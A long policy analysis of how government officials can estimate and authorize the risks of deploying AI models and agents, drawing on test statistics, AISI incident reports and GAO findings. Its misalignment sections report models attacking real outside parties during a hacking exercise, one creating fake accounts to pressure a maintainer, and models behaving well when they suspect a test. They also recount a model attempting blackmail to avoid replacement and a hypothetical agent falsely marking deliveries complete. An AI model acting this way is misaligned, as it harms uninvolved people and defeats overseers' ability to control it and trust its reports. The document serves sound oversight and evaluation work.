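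The reply is right about who may set the tolerance, but a tolerance needs a limit. The department's weapons safety standard provides a usable example. It ranks each hazard by severity and probability and refers the worst to a more senior official. Hegseth's sentence ranks two kinds of risk but does not quantify either. An official whose assistant gets one answer in 400 wrong cannot tell from that sentence whether the department would tolerate one in 40.

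The most workable reading is that Hegseth has raised the burden of proof for delay. An official who wants to wait should be able to name the harm that more testing might prevent and explain why it outweighs the harm of waiting. The official could also authorize the system for a few hundred users for a short period, which would put it into use while limiting any damage. That would fit Hegseth's preference for field experiments with feedback "within days not years."

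Officials may not feel free to use this discretion. Lopez reports that Hegseth promised a wartime approach to "people and policies that block this progress" and listed authority to operate as one of the barriers. Under the Department of War strategy, the chief digital and AI officer ranks projects by speed and impact and reports monthly to the deputy secretary. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Hegseth did not ask for a count of wrong answers or harmful actions. If the department recorded these, along with how long each system waited for authorization and what testing found during that time, officials could check whether delay had been the larger risk for each kind of system.

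## Whether the risk of model behavior can be estimated

To weigh delay against a possible flaw, an official needs to know how likely the model is to fail and how much harm a failure would do, but often lacks these numbers. Testing can provide an estimate of the likelihood when failures are fairly common and the tests resemble real use, as with the wrong deadlines from the veterans' assistant. It provides much weaker evidence about rare failures, people who are trying to make the model fail, and models that behave differently when they recognize a test. Testing the model alone shows little about the amount of harm, which depends mostly on what people do with an answer and what the model's account can access.

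### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a model passes all of *n* tests. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, since a model that fails once in 10,000 uses will usually pass 100 tests in a row. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run makes a given failure rate implausible once this chance drops below 5 percent, and the boundary lies where

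(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When *n* tests produce no failures, 3/*n* is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. This bound holds only if the tests are independent and representative of real use. The table applies it to a platform that handles a million requests a day. GenAI.mil would reach that volume if each of its half a million near-daily users made two requests a day.

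| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

The model may fail far less often than this upper bound. But an official whose only evidence is 3,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out 1,000 failures a day, and accepts that possibility by signing.

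Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Civil aircraft regulations call for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test for a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing does not make this method practical. For one program with a known history of repairs, the paper estimates that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years.

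Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another 1,000. By the same reasoning, a model with 3,000 clean tests has an even chance of failing at least once in its next 3,000 uses, which take about four minutes at a million uses a day. An observer needs other grounds for confidence to be more optimistic, and Littlewood and Strigini found that for very high targets, nearly all the confidence must come from those other grounds. For example, someone who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will typically run for a million hours before failing must essentially have believed it before the test.

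Computing has become much cheaper since then, and a machine could put a billion prompts to a model, but someone would still have to mark the answers. At one minute each, 1.1 billion answers would take about 9,000 years of full-time work. Automated marking is faster, but if the marker overlooks half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that as lengthy test runs become affordable, doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the judge of the results can be trusted.

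Most federal uses, however, do not need the reliability of a flight computer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that safety tests are informative about common failures but nearly worthless for very rare ones, and that anyone can calculate the failure rate at which this changes. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 tests in a row, and seven of the eight public test sets she examined have at least that many. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes 2,995 tests, more than any of the eight contains.

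Kaur also relates the number of tests needed to how bad each wrong decision would be. An official might consider approving an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and think the model equally likely to fail 1 percent of the time or half that often. About 915 tests without a failure would then justify approval. If the two possible rates were instead one failure in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the official would need about 92,000 such tests.

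These figures also depend on each test adding something new, but test writers often produce many variations on a few templates. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 120 templates with 25 variations each, and the results within a template are mildly correlated, at 0.1. The standard correction, which Kaur treats as a rough guide, makes them equivalent to about 880 independent tests. The number of possible failures then rises from 1,000 to about 3,400 a day.

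### Error

Errors are the easiest behavioral risk to measure, because an agency can collect real questions, look up the right answers and count how many the model gets wrong. If the veterans' assistant gets 10 of 4,000 deadline questions wrong, the best estimate of its error rate is one in 400, with a 95 percent range from about one in 830 to one in 220. With 200,000 such questions a year, the agency should expect between 240 and 920 wrong deadlines. The agency can use this estimate as a likelihood, but only for this task and this version of the model.

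The impact of wrong answers also depends on how users act on them, which testing the model cannot reveal. If one veteran in five relies on the assistant's date without checking it, and each of them misses the appeal as a result, 500 wrong answers lead to 100 missed appeals. The program office could estimate that share by telephoning a sample of users.

General rankings of models are a poor substitute for such a test, though one of them measures guessing, which the agency should look for. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs AA-Omniscience, which tests models on factual questions from many fields and penalizes wrong guesses. The top accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* around September 2026 was 67 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's missed questions that it answered wrongly instead of admitting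 that it did not know.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Suppose each answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If one guesses on 60 percent of the remaining 400 and the other on 5 percent, the first gives 240 wrong answers and the second gives 20.

An agency that compared only accuracy would consider these two models equal. A low rate is not enough either, since a model can achieve it by declining nearly everything. The lowest rate in the firm's listing, 1 percent, belonged to a small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

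These percentages don't measure the error rate of the veterans' assistant, because the benchmark requires models to answer hard questions from memory, whereas the assistant can read the agency's own pages. If the assistant's true rate of wrong deadlines is one in 400, an official who took the top accuracy of 67 percent to mean a one in three chance of a wrong deadline would overstate the risk more than a hundredfold. The benchmark is more useful as a warning to check what the assistant does when the pages contain no answer.

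A test can also understate the risk if its questions are easier than the real ones. Suppose the assistant errs on 10 percent of questions from veterans who have received two decisions with different dates, and on one in 1,000 of all others. If the two-decision cases make up 1 percent of the test but 20 percent of real questions, the measured error rate is about one in 500 and the actual rate is about one in 48. A larger test with the same mix of questions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

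Kaur found such a mismatch when she compared two widely used safety test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By a measure based on shared words, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests, and a measure based on meaning gave almost the same result. The comparison is a little unfair, because the two sets imitate people with bad intentions and the real requests were mostly ordinary. Still, it shows that a perfect score on either set places no limit on errors in everyday use. For misuse, the most important comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur could not make it because she knows of no large public collection of them.

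### Misuse

The likelihood of misuse depends on how often people try it and how often the model helps them. Tests measure only how often the model helps. How often employees try, for example by asking the department's assistant for a profile of a former spouse, depends on the workforce, and agencies can get some idea of it from past cases of improper searches. If a new kind of abuse has no past cases, the official faces uncertainty in Knight's sense and has no rate to put in the assessment.

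The second part is also unlike an error rate, because a person who gets a refusal can try again. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a model's refusals, an abuser who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. People also learn from failed attempts, and software can automate that learning. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, announced an automated technique that produced attacks effective against the best-defended systems. Testing a model before then on a fixed list of prompts would not have measured its resistance to that technique, even if the model had refused every prompt.

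The same clean record can therefore support very different claims. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a harmful task that takes four steps. Testers try each step ten times, and the agent fails every time. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the testers can claim with 97.5 percent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they can claim this for only 10 attempts.

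Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's analysis, the strength of that evidence depends on whether the method of attack separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. If a determined expert would break 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones, a single failure by that expert is as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean results from a standard list of prompts for a rare harm. If the expert would break 90 percent of both kinds, the failure gives no evidence either way. Few published results include the necessary comparison, a test of the same method on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur adds that an expert who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each one based on the last, has run one trial, not 100.

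An attacker who can wait presents a problem that better testing cannot solve. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, studies outsiders who have lasting access to something the model reads and who do nothing until an evaluator has approved the system. Until then the system behaves exactly like one that nobody is attacking, so no test can tell them apart. Suppose approval covers *H* tasks that nobody inspects, failures occur at rate *c* without interference and at rate *v* with it, and a sound system passes the evaluation with probability *g*. The attacker can then cause at least

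*H* × (*v* − *c*) × *g*

additional failures on average. With 10,000 tasks, failure rates of 50 and 1 percent, and a 95 percent chance of passing, that is about 4,650. A stricter test does not reduce the figure unless it also rejects more sound systems.

Singh then measured the effect in randomized trials with a simulated banking assistant. Interference that began only after approval added 1.98 security violations for every four tasks, with a 95 percent range from 1.67 to 2.29. In a separate experiment, continued monitoring, with the ability to withdraw approval at any time, cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, although the assistant also completed fewer tasks. Singh's attacker is a worst case, with privileged access that most people who misuse a federal assistant would not have. Even so, the result gives authorizing officials a strong reason to treat a test before approval as evidence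 only about that period.

Impact is easier to estimate here than likelihood, because an assessor can check the permissions to see which files the assistant can open for each employee.

### Misalignment

Testers look for misalignment by putting a model in a situation where it could pursue a task by unacceptable means and watching what it does, because nobody can write a list of questions with right answers for it. An accident in July 2026 produced some of the best evidence so far. AISI was measuring how well several models could hack, with an exercise in which each had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that testers deliberately gave the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations that had nothing to do with the exercise.

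Nine of the ten cases came from a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had 43 runs, so its rate was 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 36 percent. The other models together had one case in 79 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

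The 21 percent figure comes from a hacking exercise run with the safeguards off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that testers had not told the models to stay off the internet. The figure does not show how often the same model would overstep while sorting records requests with its safeguards on. It does refute any claim that the conduct is too rare to consider, a claim that a single confirmed case can disprove but thousands of clean runs cannot prove.

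In its October investigation, AISI tried to establish whether the model had misunderstood its situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the exercise with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the internet. They inserted into the model's working notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

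Because of this gap between answers and conduct, an assessor who wants to know what an agent will do has to give it tasks and observe how it acts. It is easy to ask a model many questions about what it should do, and Mythos 5 would have done well on such a test once it had the facts. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

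To find out how general the behavior was, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on them. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party and read the models' reasoning to see why some did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
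| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so its rate could rise if an office gave it an account that made the same step easy. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the reason an official would want, but newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, which weakens its zero as evidence.

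In only 2 percent of its runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that it was being tested, though it identified the purpose of the exercise 45 percent of the time when researchers asked afterward. The more recent Anthropic models attacked far less but were much more aware of being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether they were better aligned or just better at recognizing a test. Suspicion can also make a model look worse, because a model that believes nothing is real may do things it would not do in an office. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that its tools were returning invented results.

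Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognizes 90 percent of them as tests and behaves well for that reason. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and at a million uses a day, the possible failures rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a day. In practice, the agency would not know which 300 tests to count, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

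*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by four frontier models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. But two of the models often refused to engage with the work, and a refusal is little evidence of how a model would have done the task.

Records of real use avoid the problem of recognition, but a rate calculated from them depends on what counts as an opportunity for the behavior. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for cases in which a Claude model had broken into outside systems. The search found four, or about one in 120 million, all from hacking exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. However, most of the transcripts gave the model no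 opportunity to break into outside systems. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought internet access was possible, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, almost entirely because of the choice of what to count as an opportunity. The first search also missed the set of transcripts that held the fourth incident, so its count of incidents was too low.

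For misalignment, an official can learn that a model sometimes oversteps, which conditions make this more likely, and roughly how models compare in those conditions. The official cannot yet estimate a defensible yearly rate for a particular office. An agency has more control over impact, the other half of risk, than over likelihood. AISI learned from its own accident that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

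### Narrow tasks and capped damage

The case for estimation is strongest when the task is narrow and a correct answer is easy to recognize. For example, ordinary software can calculate an appeal deadline from the type of decision and the date on the letter, then compare it with the assistant's answer. The agency can measure both how often the assistant gets the date wrong and how many of those errors the check catches. If the assistant gets one date in 400 wrong and the check catches 95 percent of the errors, one date in 8,000 will be wrong and undetected.

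If possible, the agency should not use a second language model as the check. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program in the hope that their mistakes would differ. The versions failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A letter that confuses one model may well confuse another, in which case multiplying their error rates would greatly underestimate the chance that both fail.

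Systems that seldom receive inputs are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli's million years of testing applied to a computer that handles ten inputs a second. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes 1.3 years. For one input a month, it takes 16 days. They thought few real-time systems would qualify. Many office tasks would, such as having a model draft one budget forecast a month, provided someone can tell a good forecast from a bad one.

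*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a way to learn about rare failures before they occur. Its method estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, even when that chance is tiny, rather than counting bad answers. It then measures how the highest of these chances rises with the number of questions and projects the trend to the scale of real use. The projection depends on the test questions resembling future ones, so the paper suggests drawing them from past use or a small trial. A pilot would supply such questions. If 300 employees each make 10 requests a day for 20 working days, the agency has 60,000 real requests, and if reviewers find no serious failure among them, the simple bound is already one in 20,000.

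A limit on permissions can let an official estimate the impact even when the likelihood is unknown. Suppose the records agent may close at most 50 requests a day, and staff reopen and check 10 of them. If the agent wrongly closes five a day, the staff have a 69 percent chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 90 percent chance by the end of the second. If it wrongly closes all 50, they find out the same day. The official can sign without estimating how often agents overstep, knowing that the likely damage is a few dozen requests, all of them recoverable. This works because closing a request is reversible. For irreversible harms, such as a leaked file or a strike on the wrong vehicle, a limit has to prevent the action altogether.

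### Safety cases

The safety case, which AI companies have borrowed from safety engineering, combines such pieces of evidence into one argument about a stated use. AISI has published a template for arguing that a model cannot do some kind of harm, and an example safety case that relies on safeguards against misuse. The approach suits an authorizing official because the official starts with the use and works out what would have to be true for it to be acceptable.

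For the veterans' assistant, the claim might be that wrong answers will cause fewer than ten missed appeals a year. The argument would run as follows:

1. Veterans ask 200,000 deadline questions a year, according to the agency's logs.
2. The assistant gets at most one in 220 wrong, the upper end of the range from 4,000 real questions. That is about 920 wrong dates.
3. The software check stops 95 percent of them, which leaves 46.
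4. One veteran in five relies on the date without checking it, which leaves about nine missed appeals.

Each step states a fact that someone can dispute. If a survey shows that half of veterans rely on the date, the total rises to 23 and the claim fails. An official can also see which step to improve, and may find, for example, that a better check costs less than improving the model.

The same method works poorly for the department-wide assistant. The first step of its safety case would require a list of uses, and the argument would have to assume that the model does not overstep in situations nobody has tested. An inability argument could once have supported that assumption, since a model that lacks the ability to hack can't do so by accident. That argument no longer works for frontier models, whose hacking ability was the reason for AISI's July exercise.

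Experience in other industries is also a reason to be modest about these estimates. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses used to authorize operation "are so often wrong," and he does not attribute this to bad intent. Combining several kinds of evidence helps less than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that a good development record followed by a long clean test justifies only somewhat more confidence than either alone. Part of the problem is that one wrong assumption in a safety case can make every later number irrelevant. An official could guard against this by requiring staff to keep measuring the facts behind each step of the case after the system starts operating.

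Some engineers question whether software has to meet such extreme targets. Bishop takes up that question in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, while accepting that testing cannot establish the levels of reliability that avionics demands. Littlewood and Strigini's later article includes the option of setting a less demanding requirement, at least when a system is new, and openly treating the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk. For a department-wide assistant, the authorization package could then state that testing has ruled out a rate above one serious failure in 20,000 requests but has not established a lower limit. At a million requests a day, that allows up to 50 serious failures daily, and the official would have to decide whether the department can accept that many.

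## What information reaches the official

Test results can affect an authorization only if the official sees them before signing. The required contents of the authorization package cover security and privacy, so evidence about a model's behavior usually reaches the official because someone chose to add it or the official asked for it. Developers and outside assessors now publish much of this evidence, but no public federal rule appears to require anyone to give it to the official.

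### An agent proposed for a Secret network

Suppose a military logistics headquarters wants to put an AI agent on a network that carries information classified up to Secret. The agent would read supply reports, draft requests for trucks and fuel, and update the database that planners use to schedule deliveries. An AI company trained the model, a contractor built the agent around it, and a cloud company runs the servers, which are already authorized. The headquarters expects the agent to handle 2,000 requests a month.

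The agent could confuse two battalions with similar numbers and send fuel to the wrong one, which would be an error. It could mark late deliveries as complete to shorten its queue, which would be misalignment. A soldier with a valid account could misuse the agent to piece together the movements of a unit he has no reason to follow. The table shows what an official would learn about such behavior from a typical package.

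| Document | Who writes it | What the official learns about the agent's behavior | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | System owner | The agent's purpose and the main security findings | How often it does the job wrongly |
| Security plan | System owner, with material from the contractor | Which files and databases the agent can read or change | What it tends to do with that access |
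| Privacy plan and assessment | System owner and privacy staff | Which personal data it handles | Whether it would help a user build a profile of someone |
| Security assessment report | Control assessor | Whether access limits and logging work, and perhaps whether planted instructions can hijack it | How it acts on honest instructions |
| Evidence on the model from Assess Only | Project team, using what the developer discloses | The model's origin, software components and scan results | Training details and known failures that the developer keeps to itself |
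| Plan of action and milestones | System owner | Known weaknesses and planned fixes | Any behavior that nobody recorded as a weakness |
| The cloud host's package | Cloud company and its assessors | Nothing directly | Everything about the agent |

The security plan is the most useful of these because it lists the agent's permissions, which limit the harm the agent can do. An official who reads it closely would notice that the agent's account can mark deliveries complete, and could ask why it needs to. The assessment report might give false reassurance about this permission. The assessor would check that the database logs every change the agent makes, but the system would pass that check even if the agent had falsely marked many deliveries complete.

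Useful evidence may exist but never reach the package. Suppose the contractor ran 600 practice requests before handing over the agent, and in nine of them the agent marked a fuel delivery complete without confirmation. At 2,000 requests a month, that rate would produce about 30 such errors a month. The contractor's engineers noted the problem in their own records, reworded the agent's instructions and moved on. They hid nothing, but the contract did not require them to report the results, the system owner never saw their notes, and the assessor was testing security controls. If the official had known, he could have required a planner to confirm each completed delivery.

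An agency could get such results by writing a testing requirement into the contract, but agencies are poor at learning which terms work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spoke to officials at the General Services Administration and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. The officials said their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned from buying AI. GAO concluded that the agencies were missing chances to reuse good contract terms on testing and data rights.

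The Defense Department's manual and guidance on testing AI include several formats for behavioral evidence, which Courtney (2026) describes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. Model cards document models, data cards document datasets, and assurance cases are much like the safety case for the veterans' assistant. The manual also requires the government to test with data that the contractor did not use for training, since a model can do well on examples it was trained on.

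Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, finds that each military service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, including how many tests to run and which attacks to try. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts aircraft engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not have to accept the Air Force's assurance case, or even read it. A Navy authorizing official who did read it would have trouble judging how demanding the tests had been.

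The Army has automated some of the testing. *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a tool called ARGUS that runs more than 1,000 tests for problems such as prompt injection, bias and harmful content. It can also block malicious prompts or outputs while a system is running. Its results would strengthen the logistics agent's package, particularly on hijacking and misuse. General tests like these would probably miss the false deliveries, because recognizing a false delivery requires knowing how the headquarters confirms deliveries.

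M-25-21 requires that the signer receive an independent reviewer's comments, but this rule does not apply to a Secret network because it is a national security system. Congress may have created another way to inform the signer. Courtney reports that the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the department to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. The framework would help authorizing officials if it required testers to send them the results. The same act's section on AI security lists threats such as tampering, prompt injection and theft of the model, all of which involve an attacker.

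### What GAO found in ten military AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026) is the best recent source on what Defense Department project offices know about their own systems. It covers Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

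GAO surveyed ten services, agencies and commands in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes gives these results:

- Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified risks in operating the system, and four said they had not.
- Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
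- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's six tenets for Responsible AI.

An authorization package cannot contain what the project office does not know. If the office has not decided whether anyone will monitor the outputs, the official cannot rely on monitoring to catch what testing missed. The four offices that had identified no risks may have safe systems, or they may not have looked for risks yet. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that some of the projects were at an early stage.

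The survey does not show what authorizing officials received, because GAO asked people who helped build the projects. GAO also warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The tenets are weak as a requirement. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction.

Two answers apply directly to the logistics agent. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the full report, says that the Marine Corps could not get Responsible AI tools in the classified environment. A team building for a Secret network might therefore have to test its agent elsewhere, on invented supply reports. The Air Force answered that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If a supplier withholds this information, the project team cannot give it to the official.

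An official who wants expert help has few people to ask. CDAO received authority in 2023 to fill ten Responsible AI positions, including one for an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 it had filled only three. That is one person for every 126 reported uses of AI, and these staff also work on policy and training. CDAO told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the other seven positions while it restructured.

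The department's working council on Responsible AI, where the services could have shared information, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO they had problems during that period that collaboration would have helped solve. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22, according to NPR.

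### Three systems that officials could not see into

Officials dealt with secretive suppliers and missing records well before they had to authorize AI agents. Two of the following cases concern ordinary security, but they show what officials do when they know important information is missing.

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a defense company, built the prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. It was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after Anduril won the contract. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote a memo calling it "very high risk." BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters story, quotes the memo's main finding, "we cannot see what users are doing."

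Any authorized user of the Army's early NGC2 prototype could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. A review of one found 25 severe flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still to assess. Chiulli also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system," Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

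Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Collins (2025) also reports that the Army's chief information officer said the memo had helped the service sort and fix the problems. An Army official told Axios that, by August 2026, every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the operational environment (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). The Army now considers the system ready for wider use (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). By the Army's account, the blunt assessment led to repairs within weeks and did not stop the program.

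The review of Microsoft's GCC High went much worse. GCC High is a set of cloud services, including email, for sensitive government data. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, reviews cloud services so that each agency does not have to do a full review of its own. According to ProPublica, which drew on internal records and interviews, FedRAMP asked Microsoft in 2020 for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. Reviewers offered to start with email alone. They spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but never got diagrams as detailed as they wanted.

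FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and told Microsoft it would have to start over. A new director reopened it in 2024. The new team managed to examine only two of the many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." On December 26, 2024, FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, largely because agencies already depended on it. A cover report warned agencies that the product carried unknown risks.

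Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. That may explain some of the delay, although reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail. The firms that assessed GCC High also had a conflict of interest, because Microsoft hired and paid them. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two of the firms had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. One, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and the other did not respond to questions.

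Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain government systems, although the Justice Department barred non-US citizens from such work without a waiver. The written security plan that Microsoft gave the department did not mention these engineers, and an official who read the entire package would not have learned about them. The company says it told officials in other ways before 2020, but a Justice employee said the department learned of the practice from ProPublica's reporting.

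*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) offers this history as a warning about AI, which agencies often buy as a cloud service. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that agencies got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August through a FedRAMP-authorized version of ChatGPT. Weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's advanced models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack. FedRAMP reviews how a company protects its service, so an official who relied on that authorization alone would learn nothing about such conduct.

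The case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, does concern a model's behavior. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). They said that a GSA team had written a report on Grok's safety failures and attributed them to a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance" when the model ran without added safeguards. The National Security Agency had found particular security concerns in a classified review in November 2024. Matthew Johnson, the Defense Department's chief of responsible AI, led a team that questioned, in memos sent up the chain of command, whether Grok met government standards.

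Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes a passage saying that these warnings came before the department agreed in February 2026 to allow Grok in classified settings. Futurism, citing the same reporting, says the concerns at GSA reached the agency's head, Ed Forst. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that Johnson left in February partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. A department spokesman said the department was excited to have xAI on board, and GSA said it evaluates all frontier models rigorously.

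The public record does not show whether any authorizing official saw the memos, the GSA report or the classified review. A memo sent up a chain of command does not automatically become part of an authorization package, and the official who signs may work in a different chain. In a letter of March 15, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) said it was unclear what documentation xAI had given the department about Grok's safety controls, and asked whether the department had tested the model at all. The department may have had good answers. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that Grok was useful for playing an adversary in war games.

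### What developers and outside assessors produce

Much of the public evidence about a commercial model comes from its developer. A system card, the report a company publishes when it releases a model, usually outlines how the company trained the model and gives results from tests of dangerous abilities, harmful requests and unwanted behavior. Companies can be frank in these cards, as when Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that the model often tried to blackmail an engineer in an invented scenario where it was about to be replaced.

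A system card would serve the logistics headquarters as a warning about what to test. The company that sells the model writes the card and chooses which tests to run, and it knows nothing about fuel deliveries. The agency may also get a different version of the model from the one the card describes. Anthropic said in June 2025 that the models it had built for national security customers refused less often when working with classified information. The refusal results in a public model's card might not hold for a version like that.

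Independent assessors can check some of what a developer reports. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

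These assessors can see problems that testing a finished product could not reveal, such as a safety test the company ran but did not publish. Their reports concern a company and its models, so the headquarters would still have to test its own agent. Redactions could also remove information the official needs. An official with a security clearance might be suitable to read the full text, but would probably need the company's agreement.

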